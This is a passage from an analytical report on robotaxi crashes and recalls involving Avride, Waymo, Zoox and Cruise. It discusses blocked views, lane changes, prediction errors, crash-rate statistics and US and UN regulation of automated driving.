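The reports give where each vehicle was going, roughly how fast the Waymo car was travelling and what blocked the view. They omit when the hidden road user became visible and what the planner had assumed about the hidden space, so readers can't tell whether the planner made a mistake or whether another planner would have avoided the crash. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the situations were hard for both sides, since neither the automated car nor the other road user avoided a collision. But nobody files a report when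 the two miss each other, so the records don't show how often such encounters end safely.

Reports of test drivers taking control provide a little of this missing information. According to Nyberg and colleagues, Apple reported 11 cases to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2023 in which a safety driver took over because something obstructed the sensors' view.

All three crashes involved crossing paths at intersections. In the first two, the obstruction was moving in the opposite direction and would soon have passed, unlike the truck beside the ramp.

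### Crashes during lane changes

The clearest official record of lane-change crashes concerns Avride, a company whose automated cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation in May, reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin from a fleet of about 200 vehicles. NHTSA reviewed videos of every crash. Some show Avride cars changing lanes into the path of vehicles close alongside, or directly into them. Others show Avride cars failing to slow for vehicles ahead or hitting stationary objects. A human operator was in the driver's seat in every crash, and there was one alleged minor injury.

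NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence." The agency did not mention blocked views in its summary. The problems in this record involved cars alongside in the next lane.

Avride recalled its software in August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which the company wrote, the software could merge or swerve into the next lane without yielding or leaving a safe margin. It could do so with too little warning for the operator to step in. Avride says the cause was that the system could, in some scenarios, carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". Updates released between January and March now restrict which lanes the car may enter and block a lane change when the software detects a potential conflict. Like the safety filters described earlier, this block works only if the software detects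 the conflict.

The last of those updates reached the whole fleet on 27 April. A report on Platform Aeronaut describes an incident in Dallas the following month. An Avride car signalled and began moving left after a traffic light, while the driver behind moved into the same lane to overtake it. The incident doesn't show that the fix failed, because the driver who pulled out to overtake a signalling car may have caused the conflict.

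Other descriptions are just as hard to judge:

- In slow traffic in Dallas in February 2026, an Avride car began to change lanes as a pickup truck in the next lane drew alongside and mostly past it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) records a speed of 3 km/h. This crash is among those that NHTSA listed when it opened the investigation.
- In Austin in the same month, a driver left a queue of cars waiting to turn left and cut into a Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car steered away, but the two still touched, according to Platform Aeronaut.
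- In Phoenix in April 2024, a Waymo car stayed put at a green light to let a pickup with a trailer merge. A collision with the pickup followed all the same, as another report on Platform Aeronaut describes.
- In Las Vegas in July 2026, an SUV came up behind a Waymo car that was slowing with its right indicator on. The SUV moved right, struck the Waymo car and then hit a utility pole. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, gives the SUV driver's injuries as serious.

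One filing describes two drivers competing for space but mentions no contact. In November 2025, an Avride car in Austin passed a driver who was signalling to move into its lane beside an off-ramp, so he had to wait. At the next red light, according to Platform Aeronaut, he pulled out from behind the Avride car and cut in front of it. The car's first move might count as a success in a simulated merge, because the test would have ended before the driver responded.

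### Recalls over wrong predictions

Recall reports contain more information about causes than crash reports do, because the company has to describe the defect. Avride's recall report describes faulty manoeuvres, and several other recall reports concern wrong predictions of another vehicle's motion.

One crash involved both a blocked view and a wrong prediction. In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was behind a long articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out of a stop. The software still estimated that the front section was moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. The bus was braking, and the car ran into the back of it. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

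A tracker that keeps an estimate of a vehicle after it goes out of sight runs this risk. Here the rear section was visible, and its slowing was evidence against the estimate. A tracker needs to use such evidence to correct its estimate of the hidden part.

In May 2025, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because their software could misjudge a car that creeps out of a driveway and then stops (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). Above 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), a Zoox vehicle could become too confident that the car would pull out, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to respond in time. In the crash that led to the recall, in Las Vegas that April, the other driver had stopped to let the robotaxi pass, but the robotaxi slowed and steered right (Carrier Management, 2025).

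A contingency plan that allowed for the car stopping would be less vulnerable to this error. Zoox didn't explain in its report why speed mattered, but stopping distance is a plausible reason. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 36 metres to stop from 64 km/h and 16 metres from 40 km/h. Zoox confirmed the fault's speed threshold in simulation and had updated the software on its whole fleet nine days after the crash.

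Planning only for the worst case can also fail. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when a driver approached at about 64 km/h in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The car predicted that he would turn right, into its path, and braked hard. He went straight and hit the car's rear right side. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) states that this happened once in more than 123,560 such driverless turns. With only one event, the true rate could be between about one in 22,000 and one in 5 million. The police considered the other driver most at fault, but Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

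Two cars running the same software are also far more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. The software may have mispredicted how the pickup would move. The recall that followed, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles.

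Waymo's two newest recalls cover 4,488 vehicles and concern closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, not merging around occluded cars (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways days before the company announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The state acted after cars drove into construction zones, not because of how they merged, but the ban also removes a source of evidence about merging at freeway speeds.

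### From crash counts to crash rates

Calculating a crash rate from the sixteen crashes among 200 cars requires the distance driven or, better, the number of lane changes made. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, Avride said that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. But a rate per kilometre could fall simply because the cars changed lanes less often.

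Comparisons with human drivers usually sort crashes by severity. In release notes for its public safety data, Waymo (2025) explains that its website now focuses on crashes involving serious injuries, any reported injury, or an airbag deployment. These crashes are easier to compare between fleets and human drivers than minor scrapes are. But the categories combine lane changes with every other kind of crash, so the overall rate would not reveal a good merging record, and a low rate could hide a poor one.

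Changes in the reporting rules make crash trends hard to interpret. According to IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, companies at first had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Since 16 June 2025, the thresholds have been closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

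A benchmark for merging would also need a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash while merging for every 10 million kilometres. An automated fleet would have to cover about 30 million kilometres without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. If it had one crash, it would need about 47 million. After each major software update, it is unclear how much of the earlier distance still counts.

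### What regulators require

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval, so much of the federal oversight of automated driving happens after something has gone wrong. In the Avride case, the incidents under investigation began in December 2025, NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2026, and the recall followed in August, months after the company had changed the software. NHTSA works on new federal rules separately and reports on them to Congress twice a year, most recently in *Research and Rulemaking Activities on Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

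Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations test some systems before they go on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, contains a formula for cut-ins. In its original text, the car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that moves into its lane at a steady speed if the time to collision at that moment is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

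where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough to match the other vehicle's speed, and the second allows for a delay. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

The requirement also applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so it doesn't cover a car that comes out from behind a truck and is in the lane half a second later. The formula covers only vehicles that cut in ahead of the automated car, so passing this test doesn't show whether the automated car can choose a safe gap itself.
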